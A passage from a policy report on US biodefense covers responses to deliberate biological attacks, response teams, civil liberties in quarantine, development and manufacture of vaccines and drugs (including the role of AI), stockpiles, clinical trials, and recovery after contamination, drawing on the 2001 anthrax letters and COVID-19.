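Travel limits can also do harm. Gounder notes that the United States imposed no travel ban during the Ebola epidemics of 2014 and 2018–2020, and that the World Health Organization advised against one in 2026. The 2014 epidemic is the closer comparison, because responders in 2018–2020 had a vaccine and there is none for the Bundibugyo virus behind the 2026 outbreak. *New US Ebola Travel Restrictions* (Doran, 2026) describes the money and planning American health workers need to spend 21 extra days abroad. If the rule discourages them from going, it weakens the effort to stop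 Ebola at its source.

### What a deliberate attack adds

A natural epidemic usually starts in one place, but an attacker can start one in several cities, and a cordon around the first won't contain a disease that is already in the others. Health officials who try to trace every case to a single first patient will fail, and may waste days before they see why. Each state will also be working under its own laws. If one state closes its schools and its neighbour has banned closures, families will cross the border and carry the virus with them.

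The place of release is also a crime scene. The FBI may want to seal a railway station for days to collect evidence, while health officials want to publish its name at once so that passengers come forward for treatment. Agencies should settle such disputes in advance, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that agencies rehearse only for known diseases and still lack overall plans for novel ones. If silence would leave exposed people untreated, officials should name the station.

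There may also be a second attack, so a governor cannot safely send every nurse and laboratory team to the first city. Federal troops may not be available to fill the gap. In *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, an interview with the law professor Goldsmith, Sherwood-Randall describes an enemy releasing a disease in the United States just before a war to stop American forces from deploying. The troops would then be ill or on their way overseas.

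False information could undo an otherwise sound response. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI handled thousands of reports of suspicious powder, almost all of them harmless. With AI, one person could produce fake evacuation orders in a governor's voice, or hundreds of convincing reports of new release sites. People who obey a fake order may carry the disease to another city, and people who have seen several fakes may ignore a real order. States could prepare by publishing every health order in one well-known place, where residents and journalists can check it. This would cost very little, though it would not stop the fakes.

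### Bio Emergency Services Teams

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose Bio Emergency Services Teams, which they describe as a national biological "fire department". A team would travel to an incident with advanced diagnostic equipment and AI tools for analysing the pathogen, and would consult specialists elsewhere. Certified private laboratories would provide extra staff and capacity in a large emergency. The proposal follows the example of the Energy Department's Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which has responded to nuclear incidents for five decades.

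The comparison with nuclear incidents is only partly convincing. A nuclear device is in one place, and instruments can detect its radiation immediately. By the time anyone notices a biological attack, patients may be spread across twenty cities, and there may be no site to visit. The teams would be most useful when there is a site, such as a building full of anthrax spores, or when a small county faces a disease its laboratory cannot identify.

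They would also add to the response teams that already exist. CDC has a rapid response team that mainly supports health authorities during outbreaks abroad, HHS can send medical teams to disasters, and every state has a National Guard team trained to identify weapons of mass destruction. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that no existing federal health team has dedicated staff, technical support and responsibility for both deliberate attacks and natural outbreaks. That is a fair point, but it could equally justify merging some of these teams.

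The legal problem is more serious. The nuclear teams operate under well-established statutes and presidential policies. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues admit that without new law the biological teams would have no clear chain of command, no duty to stay ready and no authority to coordinate with states. Their plan also places the teams in a reserve of private laboratories and factories in one chapter, and in a new National Institute for Bioresilience in another. This ambiguity could easily leave the teams without a budget.

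The InterAgency Board's *Bioterrorism Preparedness & Response* (2017) recommends a network of response teams that local governments own and run to common national standards. Local teams would arrive sooner and know the hospitals and the police, but most places would never need one, and unused skills fade. Congress has tried combining military and local teams before. According to the National Academies, a defence law for fiscal year 1997 authorised $100 million for a military rapid response unit, local training and "medical strike teams" in major cities. The city teams became a grant programme that lost its separate federal funding in the early 2010s.

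A few federal teams inside HHS, trained alongside local ones, would be a sensible start. A statute should name who can send them, let them deploy before an emergency is declared, and require regular exercises. The teams should have no quarantine powers, and sending them would not lift a state's ban on the measures they recommend.

### Civil liberties

Goldsmith, who advised Sherwood-Randall's project on the law, raises the main objection in the same interview. He says that if one person with a laptop could prepare an attack, a government trying to prevent one will have to monitor individuals and companies on a much larger scale. Sherwood-Randall replies that an early-warning system needs only anonymous data about communities, and that the country can use the privacy protections it developed for counterterrorism.

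Anonymous data works for monitoring sewage but cannot identify a lone attacker, and Sherwood-Randall accepts that the government must find a way to stop an individual who endangers many others. Counterterrorism is also an awkward model, because after 2001 the government secretly collected the phone records of millions of Americans for years. Requiring a court order for each search of a person's records would be a stronger safeguard than a general promise to learn from that history.

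Another objection to quarantine is that officials may confine people for political reasons or for convenience. This risk is not limited to one party. Kennedy is a prominent critic of lockdowns, and federal health officials often invoke "health freedom", yet he kept a healthy woman in a guarded unit against medical advice. Non-citizens have even less protection. UNLV's *Isolation and Quarantine*, a set of law school notes, covers the Chinatown cases of 1900 and the 2026 rule that extended the entry ban to permanent residents. Permanent residents may have homes, jobs and children in the United States, and they are no more likely to carry Ebola than citizens on the same flight.

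Federal rules already provide for written orders and a medical review, but Perryman's case showed that the health secretary can disregard the result. Congress could make the reviewer's decision binding unless a judge overrules it within a few days. It could also compensate quarantined people for lost wages and require officials to prove that home quarantine would not be enough. These changes would make containment fairer and easier, because people who expect decent treatment have less reason to hide their symptoms.

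## Who develops, makes and distributes vaccines, drugs and protective equipment?

Private companies make almost every vaccine, drug and respirator that Americans would get after an attack. The federal government funds products that have no ordinary market, decides which ones doctors may use, and buys most of them in an emergency. The states then distribute them. In 2020 this arrangement produced a COVID-19 vaccine in eleven months, compared with a previous record of about four years for a new vaccine. The 2022 biodefense plan calls for a vaccine within 100 days.

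### From the genome to the patient

Once a laboratory has read the genome of a new virus, a countermeasure has to pass through these steps, some of which can overlap.

| Step | Who does it | Main legal basis | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | NIH, universities, companies | 42 USC 241 | Ordinary grants take months |
| Late development | Companies, with money from BARDA | 42 USC 247d-7e | Congress sets the budget each year |
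| Trials | Companies, NIH networks, hospitals | 21 CFR 312 | Each hospital negotiates separately |
| Emergency authorisation | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 21 USC 360bbb-3 | Only as good as the trial evidence |
| Protection from lawsuits | HHS secretary | PREP Act (42 USC 247d-6d) | Obliges nobody to make anything |
| Manufacture | Companies, under priority orders if necessary | Defense Production Act (50 USC 4501 onward) | Cannot create trained staff or a finished factory |
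| Purchase and storage | ASPR, which runs the Strategic National Stockpile | 42 USC 247d-6b | Mostly products for known threats |
| Delivery | States, local health departments, pharmacies | State law and federal agreements | Little money until an emergency starts |

BARDA, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, is the part of ASPR that pays companies to take promising products through the expensive final stages of development. The Global Health Technologies Coalition's *GHTC responds to request for information on PAHPA reauthorization* (2026) credits BARDA with advancing at least 127 COVID-19 products and six approved products for Ebola and related viruses. The coalition lobbies for this kind of funding, and a product can be "advanced" without reaching patients.

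The FDA normally approves a product after full trials. In an emergency it can authorise one that "may be effective", if the likely benefits outweigh the risks and there is no adequate approved alternative. It can also set a higher standard, as in 2020, when it wanted COVID-19 vaccines to be at least 50% effective, with a median of two months' safety follow-up. But in March that year it had authorised hydroxychloroquine on weak evidence, and it withdrew the authorisation in June. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn that a premature authorisation can undermine the trial that would settle whether a drug works, because patients who can get the drug anyway see little reason to risk a placebo.

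The PREP Act blocks nearly all lawsuits over a covered product, except those alleging wilful misconduct. Few companies would supply a new vaccine to 300 million people without similar protection. Injured patients must instead apply to a federal compensation programme, which by 2025 had paid only a few dozen of roughly 14,000 COVID-19 claims. That is a bad deal for the people who take the first doses, and Congress could improve it without exposing manufacturers to lawsuits.

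The Defense Production Act lets the government pay for new production capacity and require companies to fill its orders before others. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that the president used the act on 22 October, so Congress had presumably extended it. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the act by five years. Section 708, which lets competitors plan production together under government supervision, has no expiry date.

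Congress has still not reauthorised the main preparedness law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) of 2006. The act gave HHS the lead in public health emergencies and created the post that heads ASPR, according to ASPR's *Recognizing 20 Years of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026). Many of its provisions expired in September 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) describes temporary extensions of several of them, to 30 September 2025. *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, announced a bipartisan bill on 24 November, with only weeks left before unpassed bills lapse.

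ASPR and BARDA continue to operate because Congress can fund a programme whose authorisation has expired. But *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) describes a stopgap law that funds federal agencies only until 11 December. A company deciding whether to build a production line for a vaccine that only the government will buy would want a longer commitment.

### What Operation Warp Speed took

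Operation Warp Speed, launched in May 2020, was a joint effort by the health and defence departments to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. The 2022 plan's targets look very ambitious compared with what happened.

| Product | Days after scientists published the genome | 2022 target in days |
|---|---|---|
| Test that laboratories could widely use | About 50 | 30 |
| Existing drug shown to save lives (dexamethasone) | 158 | 90 |
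| First vaccine authorised in the US (Pfizer) | 336 | 100 |
| Vaccine for everyone | 465, when all adults became eligible | 130 |

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the plan's deadlines run from the official "determination" of an incident, not from the genome's publication. Counting from the health secretary's emergency declaration shortens each COVID-19 figure by three weeks, which brings only the test within its deadline. On the other hand, the figure for "vaccine for everyone" stops when everyone became eligible, and many people still had to wait for an appointment.

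The government saved time by paying for steps before it knew whether they would be needed. In July 2020, months before any result, it ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion. It also placed a similar order with Moderna and gave the company $955 million for development. Factories started production while the trials were still running. Some of the bets failed. AstraZeneca received a contract worth up to $1.2 billion, but the FDA never authorised its vaccine.

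Hussain Lalani and colleagues calculated in the *BMJ* in 2023 that the US government had spent at least $31.9 billion on the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines by March 2022. Of that, $29.2 billion went to buying vaccines and $2.2 billion to trials. Research before the pandemic accounted for $337 million, about 1% of the total, but without it the rest of the money would have bought much less.

Delivery was the weakest part of Operation Warp Speed. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then. State health officials had asked for $8.4 billion to prepare but had received about $340 million. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues add that Warp Speed relied on military contracting and logistics, which might be needed elsewhere if an attack came during a war. They want HHS to have its own regional hubs, contracts with commercial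 distributors signed in advance, and a data system that tracks each shipment until it is used. These measures are probably worth more than another vaccine candidate.

### Which steps AI shortens

The FDA authorised Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine a week after Pfizer's and 343 days after the virus's genome was published. Design took three of those days, so if AI had designed the vaccine instantly, Americans would have had it three days sooner. Making the first batch and getting it into a volunteer took 63 days, early trials took 133, the large trial took 112 to produce a result, and authorisation took another 32.

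But that was an easy case, because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that antibodies recognise. Designing a vaccine for a virus without well-studied relatives could take months, so AI could save more time.

The main gain so far is that more designs work. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, puts the success rate for proteins designed to bind to a target at about one in a thousand in 2022 and one in two in 2025. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory would have had to test about 3,000 designs at the 2022 rate, but only five at the 2025 rate. This removes weeks or months of early laboratory work but does not shorten the later stages, because a protein that binds still has to be safe, stable and effective in a patient.

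The clearest published example of an AI-designed countermeasure comes from the Pentagon's GUIDE programme, which involves Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its researchers used computers to search more than 10^17 possible versions of an antibody that the Omicron variant had made ineffective. They tested 376 in the laboratory and restored the antibody's potency with a few changes, publishing the work in *Nature* in 2024. They had started from a good antibody against a very well-studied virus, and they did not test the new version in patients. The Pentagon's chemical and biological defence programme is also setting up a Digital Biosecurity Forge, which Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe as a first attempt at shared national infrastructure for biological data and AI.

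OpenAI's Rosalind, a model for life-science research, is aimed at the same early stages. A model like this may help a researcher choose a target or plan an experiment, but it would save far less time in trials.

Volunteers in Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine trial received two injections four weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait for some of them to catch the disease. The first result came after 95 had fallen ill, 90 in the placebo group and five in the equally large vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 5/90, or about 94%. AI could help choose trial sites where a virus is about to spread, but it cannot speed up the infections themselves. A deliberate release might produce too few cases for such a trial. The FDA can then rely on animal evidence of effectiveness and human safety data for some dangerous agents, as it has for anthrax products.

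In *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, Feldman and Feldman (2025) recommend focusing on fast laboratory testing, factories that can switch products, and quicker regulation. They note that companies use AI mostly to design treatments for common diseases, which are more profitable, leaving rare and engineered pathogens to universities. The diagnosis is convincing, but working at "machine timescales", as they propose, is difficult when side effects take weeks to appear.

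A 100-day vaccine is possible only if most of the testing happens before the outbreak. Developers would take a prototype for a related virus through trials, swap in the new virus's sequence when an outbreak began, and ask the FDA to judge the result by antibody levels. Regulators already do this when they update influenza vaccines each year. Even for influenza, the Office of Rep. Larsen's draft *Influenza Act Bill Text* (2026) sets a goal of 12 weeks to the *first* doses against a pandemic strain, and gives the country three years to reach that goal.

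### Stockpiles and their alternatives

The Strategic National Stockpile holds smallpox vaccine, anthrax vaccine, antibiotics and other supplies that the government would need immediately. It is best suited to threats that officials can identify in advance. Antibody drugs and vaccines rely on recognising particular shapes on a pathogen, and a modest change in those shapes can make them useless. Such differences also arise naturally. By early 2023, new variants were resistant to every COVID-19 antibody the FDA had authorised, and the licensed Ebola vaccine targets a different species of virus from Bundibugyo, which also causes Ebola disease.

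Spending on specific threats also leaves less money for general supplies. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that nearly half the stockpile's budget had gone to one company's anthrax vaccine for much of the previous decade. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile had about 12 million usable N95 respirators, but HHS thought the country could need 3.5 billion in a severe pandemic.

Stockpiles against known threats are still needed. Anthrax is a real weapon, and a vaccine for it cannot be produced in a week. Kaelber argues that current AI tools can alter known viruses but cannot invent new ones, so countering known viruses remains the core of the defence. If Kaelber is right, the most useful additions to the stockpiles are products that still work when a known virus has changed.

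**Vaccines by virus family.** About 25 families of viruses infect people. Researchers would prepare a prototype vaccine for at least one member of each dangerous family, then adapt it when a related virus appears. COVID-19 is good evidence that this can work. Kaelber's argument also supports the method, because an altered virus still belongs to a family. The method would fail against a bacterium, or against a virus whose designer had changed the feature the prototype targets.

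Federal policy has moved away from the fastest way of making vaccines. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions, so a manufacturer can switch targets by changing the sequence and keeping most of the process. In August 2025 HHS began winding down 22 BARDA investments in mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million, arguing that they protect poorly against infections of the upper airways. Three months earlier, it had announced a $500 million programme for vaccines made from whole killed viruses. Those may give broader protection, but manufacturers must grow the virus in bulk before killing it. HHS has a point about infection, since mRNA vaccines were much better at preventing deaths than mild illness. But preventing deaths matters most in an attack, and dropping the fastest platform is hard to reconcile with a 130-day target.

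However, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that the State Department committed $50 million in 2026 to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, for countermeasures against Bundibugyo virus.

Doctors could use **broad-acting drugs** on the first day of an attack, before anyone has designed a drug for the specific pathogen. Broad-spectrum antibiotics can already treat many bacterial infections, unless an attacker has chosen a resistant strain. Viruses are harder to treat this way because they have few features in common. Remdesivir, which researchers had tested against Ebola, shortened recovery from COVID-19 from 15 days to 10 in its main US trial but did not clearly save lives. Dexamethasone saved lives by calming the patient's immune response instead of attacking the virus. It might therefore still work against a redesigned virus, but only if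 the immune response is part of the illness.

Companies have little reason to develop pandemic antivirals because there is little demand for them between pandemics. NIH put $577 million into nine antiviral research centres in 2022, but HHS moved to end the grants in March 2025. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose encouraging development through guaranteed purchases and payments at each stage.

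An elastomeric respirator is a reusable mask with a rubbery facepiece and replaceable filters. The best filters stop at least 99.97% of test particles, and they work equally well whether the particles carry influenza or a new computer-designed pathogen. One facepiece lasts for years. A hospital network in Pittsburgh that switched to these respirators in 2020 found that they cost at most a tenth as much per month as disposable N95s.

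At $30 each, respirators for 20 million health workers and other essential staff would cost $600 million, less than the stockpile's annual budget. They muffle speech, need cleaning, and have to fit the wearer's face. They don't protect against contaminated food or help people exposed before the alarm. But unlike vaccines and drugs, they require no information about the pathogen except that it travels through the air, and they would keep nurses and power-station crews at work during the months when no vaccine exists. The government should buy them first. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues include reusable equipment in their plan, alongside incentives for American and allied manufacturers, because factories can keep producing after a stockpile runs out.

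### A reserve of laboratories and factories

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' main proposal on manufacturing is a National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve, in which companies would promise a share of their capacity, perhaps 10%, for emergencies. The reserve would cover laboratory research and design, computing power, late-stage development, and manufacturing. In return, the companies would get guaranteed government business every year, faster contracting and legal protection, whether or not an emergency came.

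The model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines have promised aircraft to the military since 1951. The government has activated it only three times, but airlines stay in it because they get steady income from government contracts, which were worth between $0.7 billion and $2.1 billion a year in total between 2020 and 2024.

Switching a vaccine line to a different product is harder than using a passenger aeroplane to carry soldiers. It requires new materials, new tests and often months of adjustment, and many drug ingredients come from abroad. Ten per cent of capacity is also not very much. If the member factories could together fill 200 million doses a month, a tenth of that would be 20 million, and supplying two doses each for 340 million people would take 34 months. The reserve could supply hospital staff quickly, but the government would still need the Defense Production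 Act to claim the rest of the capacity.

A closer precedent than the airlines is the group of reserve vaccine factories that HHS began paying for in 2012, including one run by Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore. When the government needed that plant to make COVID-19 vaccine, contamination and other failures there led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth, according to a 2022 congressional investigation. The new proposal is better designed, because members would run their lines commercially and take part in regular exercises. Those exercises should include making and testing a real batch of something harmless, because a discussion around a table would not have found the problems in Baltimore.

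The plan's appendix lists four legal gaps. No statute expressly lets the government reserve private biological capacity in peacetime, and no system exists for certifying which laboratories and factories qualify. Liability protection depends on an emergency declaration and a covered product, so it would not extend to much of the preparation. This gap is easy to underrate, because a company that shares its production plans with competitors before an emergency will want protection when it shares them. The reserve would also need dedicated money, preferably without an expiry date.

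### Trials that can start in days

In the first COVID-19 wave, American researchers launched hundreds of small trials, many of which could not produce conclusive results. At the peak, fewer than 1% of hospitalised patients were in a randomised trial. Britain concentrated on a few large trials. The RECOVERY trial, which ran in ordinary hospitals with a short consent form, showed that dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The result was announced 89 days after the first patient enrolled. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that contracts with British hospitals took 196 days before the pandemic and five days once the government prioritised such trials.

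One proposal would create a National Clinical Trials Emergency Authority inside HHS. It would choose a few priority trials and run them on standing "platform" protocols, which let researchers add a new drug or drop a failing one without starting again. Any hospital with more than 100 beds that takes part in Medicare or Medicaid would have to keep a trials office, with federal contracts agreed in advance. The FDA would publish beforehand what evidence it wants for each class of pathogen, and a shared laboratory would test samples from rival products in the same way.

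This is the strongest of the three proposals because it targets a delay that AI will make more obvious. If design tools produce twenty plausible drugs in a week, someone still has to find out which ones work. Patients seem willing to join trials. A 2021 analysis found that 55% of cancer patients agreed to take part when offered a place, although only about 1% of American cancer patients had taken part in 2015. The authority would probably do more for treatments than for vaccines, because vaccine trials recruit healthy people outside hospitals.

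Letting one office decide which drugs the whole country tests is dangerous. Hydroxychloroquine had powerful supporters in 2020, and an authority under the health secretary would have faced pressure to test it. An independent scientific panel should choose the drugs and publish its reasons. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would leave approval with the FDA and require public protocols and enrolment figures, which would make a bad choice visible but would not prevent it.

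### The National Institute for Bioresilience

The third proposal is a public-private institute that would supply computing power, biological data and AI tools. Its broadest level would serve universities and small companies. Few of them could afford to train a model like Evo 2, which took more than 2,000 advanced chips and over $30 million. The institute would also use automated laboratories to produce data on what sequences do, which is the kind of data design tools most lack. A more restricted level would study dangerous pathogens and develop countermeasures in secure government laboratories, and the emergency response teams would form the top level.

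The shared data are the best reason to build a biodefense consortium. AlphaFold depended on a public collection of more than 200,000 protein structures that scientists had assembled over five decades, and no single company would have paid for that. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues model their proposal on SEMATECH, a chip-industry consortium to which the Pentagon contributed $100 million a year for five years. But chip makers had a large commercial market, while most biodefense products have only one customer.

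The restricted level is more problematic because it would support gain-of-function research and harmful biological design, and the July 2026 policy bars federal money for much of the laboratory work involved. The institute would need an explicit exemption or a narrower programme that relied on computation and harmless stand-ins. The institute would also gather the data most useful to an attacker in one place, so a single breach could do more damage than a breach at any of the laboratories that now hold parts of it.

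According to the appendix, the institute has no charter, no stable funding, no clear rules on who may use sensitive biological data, and no contracting powers designed for its work. A similar scheme has stalled for comparable reasons. In 2021 a White House council published a blueprint for a national computing reserve, based on a consortium that had lent supercomputers to COVID-19 researchers. Three years later, a government exercise showed that agencies still needed formal authority to take part and share their machines.

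## Who restores places, services and supplies after an attack?

No single agency leads recovery in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cleans contaminated buildings and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles farms, but nobody is clearly in charge of keeping essential services running or compensating the injured. In *American Biodefense*, Friedrichs (2026) finds that recovery planning is "stuck in a confused, rudimentary stage".

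Recovery consists of four tasks: making contaminated places safe, keeping essential services running, caring for and compensating the injured, and replacing the supplies that the response used up. Farms have their own row in the table because they come under different laws.

| Task | Who leads | Main legal basis | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making places safe | EPA for the clean-up; nobody clearly for the decision to reopen | 42 USC 9604 (Superfund law) | EPA's Superfund; owners |
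| Keeping services running | No clear lead: owners run them, DHS advises, FEMA coordinates federal aid after a declaration | 6 USC 652; 42 USC 5121 onward (Stafford Act) | Owners; FEMA grants, mostly to public bodies |
| Caring for and compensating the injured | No clear lead: HHS supports hospitals; the Justice Department and the states help crime victims | 42 USC 247d; 34 USC 20105; state law | Insurers, patients, the federal Crime Victims Fund |
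| Replacing supplies | ASPR for the national stockpile; states and hospitals for their own | 42 USC 247d-6b | Annual appropriations; hospital budgets |
| Restoring farms and trade | USDA, with the states | 7 USC 8301 and 7701 onward | USDA emergency funds |

Where federal leadership is missing, the work falls to the states. A March 2025 executive order calls on them to take more responsibility for preparedness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). But Friedrichs reports that the federal government used to fund more than 80% of state and local response capabilities and has cut that funding by half or more. FEMA also lost budget, staff and programmes in 2025.

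### Cleaning up after the anthrax letters

Some attacks would leave little to clean. Most respiratory viruses die on surfaces within days, so a building could reopen after a short wait. Anthrax spores, however, can survive in soil for decades. Britain tested anthrax bombs on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942 and did not declare the island safe until 1990.

The letters of 2001 held only a few grams of powder between them, but they closed some buildings for years.

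| Building | Closed | Reopened or cleared | Clean-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart Senate Office Building, Washington | October 2001 | January 2002 | About $27 million for all of Capitol Hill |
| Brentwood postal centre, Washington | October 2001 | December 2003 | About $130 million |
| Hamilton postal centre, New Jersey | October 2001 | March 2005 | About $65 million |
| American Media offices, Florida | October 2001 | February 2007 | Paid privately |

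Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia estimated in 2012 that decontamination after the letters cost about $320 million in all.

Cleaning the Hart building was quick because it was a priority and crews had to fumigate only part of it. Brentwood took longer because it was a huge industrial building, and nobody had filled one that size with chlorine dioxide, the gas that killed the spores. The Postal Service planned to reuse the Brentwood equipment at Hamilton, so Hamilton had to wait.

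EPA could pay to clean up Capitol Hill because the Superfund law, written for toxic waste, also covers "disease-causing agents". The law normally limits an emergency clean-up to $2 million or 12 months, but EPA can exceed both limits while an immediate danger remains. Private owners can't count on this money. American Media, a tabloid publisher, sold its contaminated offices in 2003 for $40,000, and the buyer took on the clean-up. Many commercial insurance policies exclude biological contamination, and the federal terrorism insurance programme lets insurers keep that exclusion.

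### Who declares a building safe?

After the 2001 anthrax attacks, responsibility for reopening contaminated buildings varied by site. Congressional officials reopened the Hart building on the advice of EPA and health agencies. At Brentwood, an independent committee of scientists reviewed the test results for the Postal Service. In Florida, the county health department lifted the quarantine. No federal statute clearly assigns the decision to reopen or sets a standard for it.

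Officials in 2001 generally required that no anthrax grow from any sample taken after the clean-up, and EPA and CDC recommended the same goal in 2012. How strict this standard is depends on how many samples crews take and how good the tests are. If crews sample *n* random spots and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that contamination covers no more than about 3/*n* of the area. So even if the test never misses a spore, 300 clean samples from a building still allow for contamination on about 1% of its surfaces.

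Sampling can miss anthrax spores. At a postal centre in Wallingford, Connecticut, the first two rounds of sampling found nothing, but later rounds found a heavily contaminated sorting machine. A 94-year-old woman whose mail came through Wallingford died of inhaled anthrax, though investigators found no spores in her home. GAO concluded in 2005 that agencies had not validated their sampling methods, which left little basis for confidence in a negative result.

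Her death also shows why officials hesitate to set any standard looser than zero. Scientists do not know how few spores can kill a frail person. But after an outdoor release over a city, a zero standard might keep whole districts closed for years, because nobody could sample every pavement and air duct. Officials would be under pressure to invent a looser standard while displaced residents waited, and people would have good reason to distrust that standard.

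EPA and CDC should publish standards for reopening buildings before an attack, with stricter ones for hospitals and schools than for warehouses. State health departments already have the power to close buildings, so they are the natural choice to decide when they reopen. EPA should not make that decision, since it would be judging its own clean-up.

### Services and victims

A biological attack leaves power stations and water pumps intact but may leave too few people able to run them. Federal planners assumed in 2006 that up to 40% of workers might be absent at the peak of a severe influenza pandemic because they were ill, caring for relatives or afraid. A utility can manage without 40% of its office staff for two weeks, but a control room with a dozen licensed operators may not be able to keep running without five of them. The utility's owner has to train substitutes and buy respirators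 in advance, usually at its own expense.

Hospitals would also be short of staff, and they would have more patients. Friedrichs cites a projected shortage of 141,000 physicians by 2038 and wants states to recognise each other's medical licences so that doctors can move where they are needed. That would be cheap, but it would help less if several regions were attacked at once.

Survivors may need care long after the emergency ends. About a year after the 2001 anthrax letters, eight of the 15 survivors in a follow-up study had not returned to work. Congress created a compensation fund for victims of 11 September but left out the anthrax victims. Infected postal workers could claim federal workers' compensation. The family of Robert Stevens, the first person to die, sued the government and settled for $2.5 million in 2011.

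No standing programme would do much better today. The programme for injuries from emergency vaccines and drugs does not cover injuries from the attack itself. The Justice Department can make grants to help victims of terrorism, but the reserve that funds them is capped at $50 million, or $5,000 each for 10,000 people. The grants require a finding of terrorism or mass violence, which investigators may not be able to make for months.

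Congress could set up a fund in advance to pay medical bills and lost wages in any declared biological emergency, whatever its origin. This would cost far more than a fund for attacks alone, since a natural pandemic could produce millions of claims. Capping payments or covering only serious injuries would control the cost. If Congress waits until after an attack, victims' compensation will depend on how much attention their case gets, and the anthrax victims of 2001 got much less attention than those of 11 September.

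### Crops and livestock

Recovery on farms starts with destroying animals or crops. USDA can order the slaughter of infected and exposed animals, and must pay the owner the animals' fair market value. The law allows USDA to pay compensation for crops but doesn't require it. Federal crop insurance covers natural causes of loss, so a farmer whose wheat caught a deliberately released disease might have trouble claiming.

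Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001 was natural, but it gives an idea of how large the effects of an attack on livestock could be. It lasted from February to September, and the authorities slaughtered more than six million animals. The National Audit Office put the cost at over £3 billion to the public sector and £5 billion to the private sector. The private losses included lost tourism income, because the government had closed footpaths across the countryside.

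An outbreak of animal disease can cost a country more in lost exports than in dead animals. After US officials found one cow with mad cow disease in December 2003, dozens of countries banned American beef, and exports fell by more than 80% the following year. For foot-and-mouth disease, international rules normally let a country regain its disease-free status three months after the last cull if it has not vaccinated. The wait is usually longer if it vaccinates and keeps the animals alive, so governments have a reason to kill healthy herds.

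Trading partners can agree in advance to ban products only from the affected region. Friedrichs recommends that USDA and the US Trade Representative negotiate agreements on controlling threats to farm animals, which would sensibly include regional bans. Many countries already accept regional bans for bird flu. They are less reliable against an attacker, who could release a disease in several distant states and give importers a reason to ban products from the whole country. The agreements should specify what evidence would reopen trade after a deliberate release, when nobody can be sure that the attacker has finished.

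### Drug ingredients from abroad

A stockpile covers the first weeks of an emergency. After that, hospitals depend on factories, many of which need foreign ingredients. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that roughly 80% of the active ingredients in American medicines come from overseas. China supplies the starting materials for 94% of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, and 70% of acetaminophen. Buying from India may not avoid dependence on China, because Indian manufacturers get many of their materials there.

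The size of the dependence on China is uncertain, with published estimates of its share of active ingredients ranging from 8% to 90%. The Brookings Institution estimated in 2025 that about a quarter of the drugs sold in the United States, by volume, contain a Chinese active ingredient, a figure Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also cite. Some of the most alarming figures, such as 99% for the steroid prednisone, are shares of imports, not of all the drugs Americans use.

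A long emergency would use up supplies. After an anthrax attack, for example, people who may have inhaled spores would take antibiotics for 60 days. At two pills a day, a million people would need 120 million pills, and a second release would create the same demand again. Patients with other infections would still need antibiotics.

Even friendly countries may stop exporting medical supplies to protect their own stocks. In March 2020, India restricted exports of 26 drug ingredients and medicines, including paracetamol, for this reason, and many governments would do the same in a pandemic. Exports could also stop because of a conflict, such as a Chinese embargo during a war over Taiwan.

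Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a law like the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided more than $52 billion for semiconductor factories. They also suggest tax credits, guaranteed purchases and production in allied countries. Making every generic drug in the United States would be very expensive, because most production moved abroad to cut costs. Stockpiling ingredients for the most important drugs would be cheaper. In August 2025 President Trump ordered ASPR to list about 26 critical drugs and acquire a six-month supply of their ingredients. This reserve is useful only if American factories can quickly turn the ingredients into pills, so the government should also pay some factories to stay ready.

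### Biotechnology as critical infrastructure

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also propose making biotechnology the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector. The existing 16 include energy, water and health care. Each has a lead agency that works with the companies in it, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, coordinates them all.

Designation would require very little of companies at first. The partnerships are mostly voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service says owners remain responsible for assessing and reducing their own risks. Duties could follow. The White House (2024) issued a memorandum directing regulators to prioritise minimum requirements for managing risk in these sectors, and a 2022 law directs CISA to require companies in them to report serious cyberattacks. But neither would require a vaccine plant to keep spare ingredients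 or restart within a set time.

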